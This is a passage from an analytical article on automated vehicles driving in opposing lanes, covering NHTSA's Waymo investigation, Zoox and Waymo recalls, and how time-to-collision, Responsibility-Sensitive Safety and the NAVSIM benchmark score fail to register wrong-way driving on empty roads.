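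On 11 June, eight days before the Phoenix stop, NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), which used broader wording. In May the agency had given the example of cars in opposing lanes "with nearby oncoming traffic". The behaviour under investigation now included "inappropriately driving in opposing lane(s) of travel", whether or not anyone was near, so the empty-road example would qualify.

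Several of the agency's questions in June went to how Waymo judges its own driving:

- How did Waymo first learn of each incident, and if it found the incident itself, by what process?
- Under what conditions does Waymo let its cars use an opposing lane?
- Which measures and criteria does it use to assess the safety of its vehicles?

An answer to the first question would show whether Waymo's own monitoring detects wrong-lane driving or whether the company also depends on bystanders filming it on their phones. News reports of the closure don't include the answer. NHTSA asked about incidents up to 30 June, so its request covered the Phoenix stop.

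NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025, after 14 months. The total had reached 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to Asianet Newsable (2025) and *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The mix of incidents had changed a great deal by then.

| Stage of the investigation | Incidents | Crashes | Incidents without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
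| Opening, 13 May 2024 | 22 | 17 | 5 (23%) |
| First letter, 23 May 2024 | 31 | 21 | 10 (32%) |
| Closure, 25 July 2025 | 367 | 109 | 258 (70%) |

The rise in the total doesn't show that Waymo's driving got worse, since the fleet grew to more than 1,500 vehicles and NHTSA had asked for several years of records. Crashes made up about three quarters of the list at the start, when the agency had mandatory crash reports and reports found online. By the end they made up less than a third, most likely because NHTSA had made Waymo search its own complaints and field reports for incidents of every kind. The published totals don't show how many of the 258 involved opposing lanes.

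Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, reports that the agency took no further action, citing two recalls and its analysis of the data. A robotaxi software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company usually fixes with an update.

Both recalls concerned collisions with objects such as poles and gates, not driving in the opposing lane. The first followed a collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a Waymo could hit a pole if several things went wrong together, including a missing road edge in the map and a low "damage score" from the software that classified the object. The second recall covered chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions and updated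 software that made them much less likely.

The recalls therefore address the kind of incident that NHTSA learned about from crash reports, and no recall addresses the wrong-lane drives, which it learned about from social media. NHTSA may have concluded that such drives were rare, or that one of Waymo's routine updates had fixed the problem. Both are plausible, but the two recall filings and the news reports of the closure contain no evidence for either.

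### Zoox searches its own driving data

Zoox issued a recall over crossing into opposing lanes, although none of its cars had hit anything as a result. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. The company then searched its data for similar events at or near intersections and, by 5 December, had found 62 cases in which a vehicle had partly or fully crossed a lane line without needing to. These figures come from Zoox's own filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

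Sixty-two cases in 101 days is about four a week. The filing gives no mileage, so it isn't possible to calculate a rate per mile or compare Zoox with Waymo. A search of driving data can find such cases from the car's position, but mandatory crash reports would have included none of them because those reports require an impact.

The filing doesn't describe Zoox's search in any detail, but the basic version of such a search is simple:

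1. Take the car's recorded position and outline, several times a second.
2. Lay the outline over a map of the lanes and flag any moment when it overlaps the edge of the car's proper lane.
3. Discard the crossings that had a good reason, such as a lorry blocking the road.

With the dimensions from the empty-road example, the second step would flag the car as soon as it was more than 85 centimetres off centre, whether or not anyone else was on the road. It can therefore catch errors that never come close to causing a collision.

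The third step is much harder. One cause that Zoox identified was "mislabeled double parked vehicles". The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means that the software labelled ordinary stopped vehicles, such as cars queueing at a red light, as double-parked. If so, the car's records would seem to justify crossing the line, and an automatic filter that relied on those labels would discard the cases Zoox needed to find. Presumably somebody looked at the recordings and saw that the vehicles were queueing.

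A search for line crossings could also miss most of the drive in the empty-road example. It might flag the moment the car entered the opposing lane, but the wheels touch no line for the next 150 metres. Comparing the car's heading with the lane's permitted direction would flag the whole stretch. But this check would fail if the position estimate were wrong by one lane, because the record would place the car on the correct side of the road. Detecting this error would require an independent source, such as the camera images.

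Zoox still had a big advantage over Tesla because it searched for the behaviour itself, while Tesla searched its records by keyword. Zoox also owns and operates its whole fleet, so it didn't depend on customers to notice a bad turn and complain. But the filing doesn't describe how the company learned of the first turn in August, so this search may also have begun only because a person saw something odd.

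Whether the 62 crossings were out-of-context failures depends on their cause. If the software mistook queued cars for double-parked ones, it made much the same error as Caroline in the 2007 traffic jam, and that error fits the definition well.

Another cause on Zoox's list was "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic in intersections". In these cases the software had apparently assessed the situation correctly and had a sensible aim, but steered badly. The wide turn in August may also have been a steering error, since a car that straddles a line isn't following even its local cues. Zoox also listed unexpected route changes, which could lead to either a steering error or an out-of-context failure. The company didn't publish a breakdown, so the 62 cases can't be used as a count of out-of-context failures.

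Fixing the problem took two updates. The first, on 7 November, addressed some of the causes, and the second, on 19 December, went to every affected vehicle in use on public roads. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including test cars with human drivers.

In the filing, Zoox said that a car that stops in front of an oncoming lane could cause a crash if another driver fails to notice it or react. The company decided this possibility was enough for a recall after talking to NHTSA about how often the crossings happened and how serious they were.

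### Inglewood and Austin, 2026

Two years after the San Francisco drive, Waymo cars were still getting into opposing lanes, and the public was still learning about it from other road users. In June 2026, a driver in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, where the streets were packed for the football World Cup, filmed a Waymo facing oncoming traffic on the left of a double yellow line. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane* (2026) reports that he feared a serious crash and that the car cut him off as it merged back into the correct lane.

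The report includes no explanation from Waymo. The software may have treated a slow queue as an obstruction and tried to go round it, as Caroline did, but the cause could also have been a failed turn or a late change of route. The incident easily passes the second and third tests, because the car was on the wrong side of a double yellow line in heavy traffic. The first is doubtful, because the car had stopped at some point and may not have had a clear road ahead, and nobody has established what it was responding to.

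In early November 2026, Chase Dowling was riding through Austin in a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, when a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with it. A second Waymo had pulled up behind the Cybercab, so it couldn't easily back away. Alvarez (2026) reported the incident in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, based on Dowling's posts on X. His photographs show the standoff but not the turn, so the account of the turn relies on one witness.

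If Dowling's description is right, the Waymo turned into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. The software may have picked the wrong lane and followed it accurately, which would be an out-of-context failure, or the car may have made a very wide turn like the Zoox one. The stop is less informative, because any system with working sensors should stop for a car directly in front of it, whichever lane it is in. Without the Cybercab there, the Waymo might have corrected itself within a few metres, or it might have continued down the wrong side of the street without anyone having a reason to photograph it.

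### Closed lanes, roadblocks and hand signals

An automated car can also follow the correct lane into a closed area. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, according to the filing for the recall that followed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Six of them were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise signs saying that a ramp was closed, and drove past them into planned roadworks. This is a good example of an out-of-context failure because, once a car has passed the sign, it may have clear lane lines and no traffic in front of it, while the sign that shows its driving is wrong is behind it. A planner that favours free space can even rate an empty lane highly.

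The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, all on 18 May. They drove between cones that marked off a closed lane. Freeway cones stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them without touching any, so they were easy to avoid as separate obstacles. But together they formed a barrier that a human driver would normally recognize and not cross.

Waymo gave two reasons for these entries, joined by "and/or". The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which fits the definition. It may also have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In that case, it could have detected the closure but made a poor trade-off, much as a person might swerve into a closed lane to avoid debris. Waymo doesn't specify in the filing which of the seven cars each reason applies to.

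Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents until it had better ways of handling closures, and restricted it again after the Bay Area incidents a month later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, states that the fault raises the risk of a crash. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car if it may be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

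Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. None caused a collision or an injury, so a regulator that waited for crashes would have had nothing to act on. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the company from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country, and on 20 November it announced a recall of 4,488 vehicles over the closed-lane problem.

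Another incident behind the ban happened on 6 November, when police were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, and an officer swerved into the gap to close it, as Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The gap was open, but the police were keeping it empty on purpose. Some local drivers may not know this procedure. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused the first time he encountered it, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the police, which shows about as much understanding as the third test requires.

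Traffic was present there, as it was when a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA investigated that incident separately. Out-of-context failures can happen in traffic as well as on empty roads, where they are easier to miss.

A failure of this kind can also end in a collision. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors, and the intersection appeared clear. The car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies reports that on the same day as its recall for closed lanes, Waymo issued a second one for this failure, having finished updating the software earlier in November. A human driver who briefly lost sight of the officer would still remember the instruction to wait.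 The mistake counts towards Waymo's crash rate because the car hit another vehicle. If the intersection had been empty, the car would still have disobeyed the officer, but the crash rate would not have changed.

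## Time-to-collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety on an empty road

Unlike a crash rate, a proximity measure can register danger before an impact or when two vehicles narrowly miss each other. But on the empty road, there is no second vehicle to measure proximity to.

### Time-to-collision with and without an oncoming car

Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. For one car behind another, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, give the formula

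time-to-collision = (distance between the cars' positions − one car length) / (speed of the rear car − speed of the front car)

On the empty road there is no front car, so time-to-collision is undefined. Software typically records infinity or skips the check. Neither triggers an alarm at a common threshold of 1.5 seconds, so the car passes for all ten seconds.

Now suppose another car is coming the other way in the same lane, 200 metres from the automated car's front bumper, also at 15 metres per second. Its speed counts as −15 in the formula, so the gap closes at 30 metres per second and the time-to-collision is 200/30, or about 6.7 seconds. The automated car's position, speed and steering are the same as before, so the score has changed only because of the other car.

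Even then, a time-to-collision of 6.7 seconds is well above the threshold. If neither car reacts, the alarm comes 5.2 seconds later, when the cars are 45 metres apart. If the automated car instead starts moving back to its own lane at once and takes four seconds to get there, the cars are still 80 metres apart when it does. The time-to-collision never drops below 2.7 seconds, so there is no alarm, even though those few seconds would have been unpleasant for the oncoming driver.

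In its proper lane, the automated car would pass the oncoming one with 1.7 metres between their sides, assuming both are 1.9 metres wide and centred. The formula wouldn't apply, because neither car would be in the other's path. So time-to-collision can distinguish the right lane from the wrong one only when another car is approaching. If a second wrong-way car were driving ahead of the first at the same speed, the closing speed would be zero, and the pair would score as well as two cars on the correct side.

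### How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety works

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more ambitious proximity measure, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from the "duty of care", the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned it into five rules:

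1. Don't hit a vehicle from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, and don't insist on it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The mathematics of RSS applies to two vehicles at a time. For each pair, it gives a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it. The situation is dangerous only if the vehicles are closer than both minimums, a definition that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses. Each vehicle must then make a "proper response", which usually means braking. A driver who does not is responsible for any crash that follows.

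When two cars approach each other in one lane, the safe distance along the road is the sum of their stopping distances. RSS calculates each one pessimistically. The driver takes a response time *ρ* to react and may even accelerate at a rate *a* during that time, then brakes at a rate *b* until the car stops. For a car with starting speed *v*, the stopping distance is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*

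The two cars get different values of *b* because Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors reason that a car going the wrong way should brake harder than one in its correct lane. They leave the values to regulators, so the numbers here are only illustrative: a response time of one second, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that second, and braking of 3 m/s² for the car in the correct lane and 5 m/s² for the wrong-way car.

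| | Oncoming car, in its correct lane | Automated car, in the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Distance covered in the response time | 16.0 m | 16.0 m |
| Distance covered while braking from 17 m/s | 48.2 m | 28.9 m |
| Stopping distance | 64.2 m | 44.9 m |

The safe distance is therefore about 109 metres. At 200 metres, RSS classes the situation as safe, even though the two cars are heading straight for each other.

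| Time | Gap | Time-to-collision | Result if neither car reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 m | 6.7 s | Neither measure gives a warning |
| 3.0 s | 109 m | 3.6 s | RSS classes the situation as dangerous |
| 5.2 s | 45 m | 1.5 s | The time-to-collision alarm goes off |
| 6.7 s | 0 m | 0 s | The cars collide |

RSS warns about two seconds earlier than time-to-collision, but this advantage depends heavily on the parameters. With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 and 8 m/s², the safe distance shrinks to about 64 metres.

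The proper response here is for both cars to brake to a complete stop. After that, each may only move away from the other. This basic response doesn't require the wrong-way car to return to its own side, so stopping nose to nose with the other car, as a Waymo did in Austin, satisfies it. A further rule requires a car to swerve or take other evasive action if the other driver doesn't respond properly and it can do so safely.

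If the wrong-way car stops as required and has no room to swerve, and an inattentive driver in the correct lane runs into it, that driver alone is responsible by RSS's definition. A court would presumably also consider why the first car was driving the wrong way.

### The five rules with nobody else on the road

None of the five rules applies on the empty road. There is nobody to hit from behind, cut in on or give way to. Nothing blocks the view, and no crash is about to happen. The automated car therefore complies with RSS for all 150 metres.

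The same thing happens in working software. *ad-rss-lib Realization* describes how Intel's open-source RSS library checks the automated car against each surrounding object in turn. If the list of objects is empty, the library has no checks to run, so the car can't fail one.

RSS does use the direction of the lane. In the original mathematics, a car's speed is positive if it is going the permitted way along its lane and negative if it is going the other way. According to Intel's *Construction of the RSS Scenes between two vehicles*, the library keeps each lane's normal driving direction so that RSS can determine whether a vehicle is going the wrong way. On the empty road, the automated car's speed would be −15, with the minus sign showing that it is going the wrong way. But RSS uses the sign only to work out how two cars should behave towards each other, so it has no effect when there is only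 one car.

If the automated car's position estimate is wrong by one lane, it will treat itself as the one in the correct lane and plan to brake at 3 m/s² rather than 5. The oncoming driver, who really is in the correct lane, may also brake at 3. The two cars then need 128 metres to be sure of stopping, but the automated car still calculates 109. In the formula's worst case, where both cars speed up during the response time, they collide with each travelling at about 7.6 metres per second. If neither speeds up, they stop about 4 metres apart.

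RSS makes some allowance for road users that the car can't see. A car must assume that any hidden spot might contain another vehicle, unless that vehicle would have to be behaving unreasonably, such as by driving far too fast. The original paper lists limited sensor range among the reasons a car might miss something, but its formal definition covers only objects hidden behind something else.

On a road with a hill, this rule could affect the wrong-way car. Suppose the road disappears over a crest 80 metres ahead, and the car has to allow for a hidden vehicle coming the other way at 15 metres per second. The hidden vehicle needs 64 metres to stop, which leaves about 16 for the automated car. To stop in that distance with the same parameters, it would have to slow to about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). RSS would flag the car's original speed as too high, but at the lower speed the car could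 continue towards the crest in the wrong lane without breaking a rule.

### What IEEE 2846 adds

An RSS calculation depends on assumptions about what other drivers might do, such as how hard they might brake. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846. It lists the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of common situations (IEEE, 2022). Most are limits on speed, acceleration, braking or sideways movement.

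In one of the situations, the paths of the automated car and an oncoming vehicle temporarily cross away from a junction. The model must include assumed values for the oncoming vehicle's maximum acceleration, minimum braking rate and maximum sideways movement within its lane. The overview gives "a legal passing maneuver" as its example of why the automated car might be in the oncoming vehicle's way. The standard does not define what makes the pass legal, and it likewise leaves right of way at intersections to local traffic law.

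*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) estimates some of these limits from nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. In the 2,832 cases where a vehicle passed another going the opposite way, the passing vehicles moved sideways at no more than 0.31 metres per second and wandered by no more than about 10 centimetres. Among vehicles with another car behind them, the hardest braking was 2.0 m/s².

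Using that figure in the RSS calculation, instead of 3 m/s² for the oncoming car, would raise the safe distance from 109 metres to 133. The figure is probably too cautious, because drivers in ordinary campus traffic have little reason to brake as hard as they can. But the difference in distance shows how much people can still disagree about the limits after agreeing on which quantities to limit.

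All of these limits describe the other vehicles. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't prescribe how the automated car itself should behave, or a test for whether a product conforms. It also doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe with each other. For instance, one company could assume that oncoming cars brake at 5 m/s² while another sells cars that brake at 3 m/s².

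IEEE (2026) reports that a May 2026 amendment to the standard added more situations and kinds of road user. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the amendment still covers the behaviour of other road users. It doesn't cover errors in what the car perceives. This exclusion matters because several of the real wrong-lane drives may have begun with a misread sign or a misjudged queue.

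### How researchers have compared these measures

Yan and colleagues tested three proximity measures on 5,050 simulated trips, 50 of which ended in a crash. Each trip covered 400 metres of a straight three-lane highway. The researchers had every vehicle's complete path, so they could work backwards from each crash to the moment when it became unavoidable. A good measure should raise an alarm by that moment and raise none on trips without a crash.

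The three measures make different guesses about the next few seconds:

| Measure | What the other vehicle does | What the tested car does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | Keeps its speed and heading | Keeps its speed and heading | Weakest overall; missed cars cutting in from the next lane |
| PEGASUS Criticality Metric | Keeps its speed and heading | Takes evasive action | Fewer false alarms, but missed an aggressive cut-in |
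| Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric | Makes the worst possible move | Makes the best possible response | Caught the most dangerous moments, with more false alarms |

In one false alarm, the third measure warned of a collision while the tested car was overtaking a car in the next lane. It assumed the other driver would steer into the tested car, which didn't happen. It also treated each vehicle as a single large circle, so it predicted contact between two cars whose real outlines never touched.

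The drive in the empty-road example ends without a crash, so the test would treat no warning as the correct output, and all three measures would get full marks for giving none. Yan and colleagues considered counting near misses as well, but decided that they were too hard to define objectively. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that a high score in the study is evidence about predicting crashes, not about detecting a car in the wrong lane.

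In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) compared 33 measures published between 1967 and 2022, including time-to-collision and RSS, and found surprisingly little agreement. They tested 51 versions of the measures on recordings of normal highway driving, crashes and near misses. On a scale from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, pairs of measures averaged 0.65.

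Singh and colleagues studied only one car following another on a straight road, both facing forwards, so their result doesn't cover oncoming traffic. A few of the 33 measures, such as jerk, don't need a second vehicle. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it measures how abruptly a car speeds up or brakes. The car on the empty road holds a steady speed, so its jerk is zero, the best possible value.

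*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof that cars following the RSS rules along a lane do not collide. The guarantee applies only if the proof's assumptions hold, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) had already warned that uncertainty about things like the road surface and the other car's brakes makes such guarantees hard to apply. They also found that a change in the environment can make a situation unsafe even if every vehicle has obeyed the rules.

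*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenes, still uses RSS distances, including the one for oncoming cars. It also calculates the physical limit, which assumes maximum braking and no response time. For two cars approaching each other at 15 metres per second each, both able to brake at 8 m/s², that limit is about 28 metres. The nuPlan benchmark's time-to-collision limit of 0.95 seconds corresponds to almost the same gap, so by the time the check fails, the cars could barely stop even if both braked fully and immediately.

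### Is it fair to expect more of them?

Engineers designed time-to-collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to prevent collisions between road users. On the empty road, these measures correctly indicated no risk of collision because nobody was close enough to be hit. They aren't faulty for missing other kinds of failure, which they weren't designed to detect.

The original RSS paper supports this defence. Its stated aim is that an automated car should never cause a crash and should make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. This duty of care concerns harm to others, and nobody else was on the road. The paper even gives miles on empty roads as an example of "low value" testing, since no other road users are there to challenge the car's decisions. The paper is right to argue against judging safety by mileage. But the empty-road car fails at something more basic than dealing with other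 drivers, on the kind of road the paper treats as uninformative.

The defence is weaker when people present these measures as a general test of good driving. A presentation on RSS hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, says RSS can help answer the question "What does it mean to drive safely?" and offers it to regulators as a performance benchmark. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* describes safe distances for "all driving scenarios". IEEE's overview puts its standard under the heading "Driving Safely" and calls it a framework for acceptable risk, although the scope statement says the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

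The formulas work as intended, but a pass is not evidence that the car drives properly. A regulator who saw only the RSS results for the empty-road drive would have no reason to ask for the video.

### Adding an imaginary oncoming car

An obvious fix is to have the software assume that there is always an oncoming car in the opposing lane, just beyond the distance the automated car can see, travelling at 15 metres per second. If the automated car is in that lane too, it has to keep the RSS safe distance from the imaginary car.

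With the parameters used earlier, the car on the empty road needs 109 metres. A car passing a double-parked lorry at 5 metres per second needs about 75 metres, because it can stop much sooner.

| Clear view ahead | Wrong-way car at 15 m/s | Car passing a lorry at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | No alarm | No alarm |
| 100 m | Alarm | No alarm |
| 60 m | Alarm | Alarm |

With a clear view of 200 metres, the repair fails because the imaginary car would have to be travelling at about 26 metres per second (93 km/h) to set off the alarm. At 100 metres, the alarm goes off for the wrong-way car and not for the one passing the lorry, but only because their speeds differ. It would also miss a wrong-way car travelling at 5 metres per second. At 60 metres, a normal view on a city street with a bend or a parked van, the alarm goes off for a manoeuvre that careful drivers make every day.

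Moving the imaginary car closer would catch more mistakes. If the software always placed it 50 metres away, even when the sensors showed a clear lane, the empty-road car would set off the alarm however far it could see. But so would nearly every car that went round a lorry. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 justified passes for every ten wrong-way drives. These figures are invented, but justified passes are surely far more common. The alarm would then go off about 10,000 times, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be for a real mistake.

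This drawback has precedents. The original RSS paper describes a car trying to join a main road beside a building that blocks its view. If the car had to assume that a vehicle might be coming from behind the building at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore lets it assume a reasonable top speed. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the measure based on worst-case assumptions about other drivers caught the most danger but also raised more false alarms.

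The software must also place the imaginary car only in lanes meant for oncoming traffic. If it placed one in front of the automated car in every lane, correct driving would set off the alarm too. The software therefore needs data on which lanes are for oncoming traffic. But with that data, it could simply compare the automated car's direction with the lane's and would not need the imaginary car.

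A subtler version would replace the imaginary car with the traffic that normally uses the road. Suppose 100 cars an hour come the other way at 15 metres per second, at random intervals. Their average spacing is 540 metres. In ten seconds, the wrong-way car travels 300 metres relative to the oncoming traffic, so the chance of meeting at least one car is about 43%. For a car travelling at 5 metres per second that takes seven seconds to pass a lorry, the chance is about 23%. An alarm set at 30% would go off for the wrong-way car but not for the car passing the lorry.

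On the same road at night, with one car an hour, the wrong-way drive scores 0.6% and the alarm does not sound. During the day, a driver who legally overtakes a tractor, spending ten seconds in the opposing lane at 15 metres per second, scores 43%, the same as the wrong-way car. The alarm responds the same way to both because their movements are the same and the calculation leaves out the tractor, which justifies the overtaking.

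*LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Lane Safety Metric, which uses an imaginary collision for a narrower purpose, grading software that detects lanes. If a car following the detected lane would leave its true lane or come close to doing so, the score depends on what the car might hit in the neighbouring lane. The calculation uses the car's speed and the neighbouring lane's direction and speed limit, whether or not that lane is occupied.

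In the empty-road example, a car has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, and the penalty starts when the detected centre is off by 80% of that, or 68 centimetres. If the neighbouring lane carries oncoming traffic, the imaginary impact is at more than 30 metres per second, and any impact above 16.7 metres per second scores zero on a scale that runs up to 1. If the neighbouring lane goes the same way at a similar speed, the score is between 0.6 and 0.8. The metric therefore gives a much lower score for drifting into an opposing lane than into one going the same way, as any driver would expect, even when the road is empty.

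Passing a lorry causes no false alarm because the metric measures how well the lane detector works, not how well the car drives. If someone adapted it to measure the car's position, every such pass would score zero. Even the original metric's score depends on which lane the tester records as the true one. If the tester records the right-hand lane, the detected centre on the empty road is 3.6 metres off and the score is zero. If the tester records whichever lane the car is in, the detector has found both lines perfectly, and the score is 1 as long as it can detect them far enough ahead.

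## The NAVSIM benchmark, whose score gave driving direction no weight

A benchmark score can penalize wrong-way driving on an empty road, which a proximity measure misses, because the benchmark's designers usually have a map that gives the direction of every lane. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving models, had such a map, but its first score gave driving direction no weight.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *NAVSIM*, and 143 teams entered its first competition. Two papers from November 2026 on new driving models, *ReactDrive* and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, still report the original score.

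### How the score works

Each test begins at one moment in a recording of a real drive. The planner gets camera images, optional lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It plans the next four seconds, and a controller steers the simulated car along that plan. Other road users move as they did in the recording, so they don't brake or swerve in response to the simulated car.

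The software then marks five things:

| Component | What earns full marks | Possible marks | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | The car causes none | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Gate |
| Drivable area | All four corners of the car stay on lanes, intersections or parking areas | 0 or 1 | Gate |
| Progress | The car gets as far along its route as a rule-based reference planner safely could | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
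| Time-to-collision | It stays above 0.9 seconds | 0 or 1 | Weight 5 |
| Comfort | Acceleration and jerk stay within limits | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |

The half mark for collisions is for hitting something like a traffic cone. The score for one scene is

collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks for everything else scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. A plan scores zero if even one corner of the car leaves the road. A planner's final score is its average over 12,146 test scenes.

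### Scoring the empty road

In four seconds, the car in the empty-road example travels 60 metres down the opposing lane. It hits nothing, its time-to-collision never falls below the limit, and its steady speed is comfortable. The opposing lane counts as drivable area because it is a lane. Progress is the distance covered along the route, which on a straight road is the same in either lane. Every component is therefore 1, and the score is 1 × 1 × 12/12 = 1.0.

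The reference planner might drive a little faster, since the car is below the speed limit. If the planner would have covered 66 metres, the car gets 0.91 for progress and about 0.96 overall. A car in the correct lane at the same speed would get the same overall score.

Driving-direction compliance would be zero on this drive, so counting it would change the result a lot:

| How direction counts | Calculation | Score |
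|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12/12 | 1.000 |
| Weight 2, like comfort | 12/14 | 0.857 |
| Weight 5, like progress | 12/17 | 0.706 |
| As a gate | 0 × 12/12 | 0 |

With a weight of 2 on driving direction, the wrong-way drive still scores more than 0.85, about what a good drive with slight hesitation could score.

Dauner and colleagues tried a direction check but left it out because of "technical issues or little impact". The second reason is believable, since planners that learn by copying people seldom drive the wrong way. TransFuser, a fairly simple end-to-end model, gets 0.980 out of 1 for direction. If nearly every planner passes a check, adding it hardly changes the ranking. But that is no longer a good reason once developers train planners to maximise the score, because the training may change how often they pass. An update after the first competition added a new version of the check,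 but the software recorded the result without counting it in the score.

The empty road would probably never appear in the test anyway. Dauner and colleagues removed any scene in which a car could score more than 0.8 just by holding its speed and heading, and on a straight, empty road such a car would score close to 1. The filtering was sensible, because this planner uses no information about the road and yet averaged 0.79 beforehand, against 0.91 for the human drivers. Afterwards it averaged 0.22 and the humans 0.95. But the filtering means that the benchmark tests direction mostly in busier or more complicated scenes, such as turns. Each scene also starts where the human driver was, normally in the correct lane, so a planner can end up in the wrong lane only if it moves there within four seconds.

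### The matched-pair experiment

Zhu and colleagues checked in September 2026 whether real NAVSIM scenes have room for wrong-way driving that the score misses. They needed pairs of drives that differed in direction but in nothing the score counts, and they built them in four steps:

1. Generate a drive that follows the centre of the route.
2. Copy it with the same speed at every moment, but shift the path 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the left or right.
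3. Keep the pair only if both drives pass the two gates, get identical marks for time-to-collision and comfort, and differ in progress by less than 10 centimetres.
4. Confirm on the map that the shifted drive goes against the direction of its lane. Some recordings come from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, so the correct side depends on the scene.

This produced 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The wrong-way drives travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the direction of traffic, about two car lengths. On average, they scored 0.000019 higher than the drives they were paired with.

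The researchers then recalculated the scores with direction included:

| How direction counts | Change on the empty road | Average change in the 42 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 2 | −0.143 | −0.157 |
| Weight 5 | −0.294 | −0.278 |
| As a gate | −1.000 | −0.797 |

The gate lowers scores less in the pairs than on the empty road because only 31 of the 42 wrong-way drives got zero for direction. If the other 11 got half marks, the gate would remove about 87% of the original scores, so a loss of 0.797 would fit an original average of about 0.92. The figure for a weight of 2 is harder to explain. Adding a weight of 2 to the existing total of 12 can lower a score by at most 2/14, or 0.143, so Zhu and colleagues must have combined the weights in some other way, which they don't describe.

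In one sense the main result was guaranteed, since a component with zero weight can't change a score. But the other checks might have caught wrong-way driving indirectly, if a car in the opposing lane usually hit something, clipped the kerb or fell behind on progress. The experiment shows that in at least 37 scenes a car can drive in the opposing lane without doing any of these. It can't show how often planners drive this way, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and kept only the pairs that matched.

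### What happened when developers trained on the score

Many developers now train planners on the same score used to grade them. They usually start with imitation learning, in which a model copies recorded human driving. Then they switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many plans and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a car is behind a slow bus on a road with a double yellow line. It can stay behind the bus and make half the possible progress, or use the opposing lane, which is empty for the moment, and make full progress. Every other component of the score is 1 in both cases.

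| How direction counts | Stay behind the bus | Use the opposing lane | Plan that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.792 | 1.000 | Opposing lane |
| Weight 2 | 0.821 | 0.857 | Opposing lane |
| Weight 5 | 0.853 | 0.706 | Stay |
| As a gate | 0.792 | 0 | Stay |

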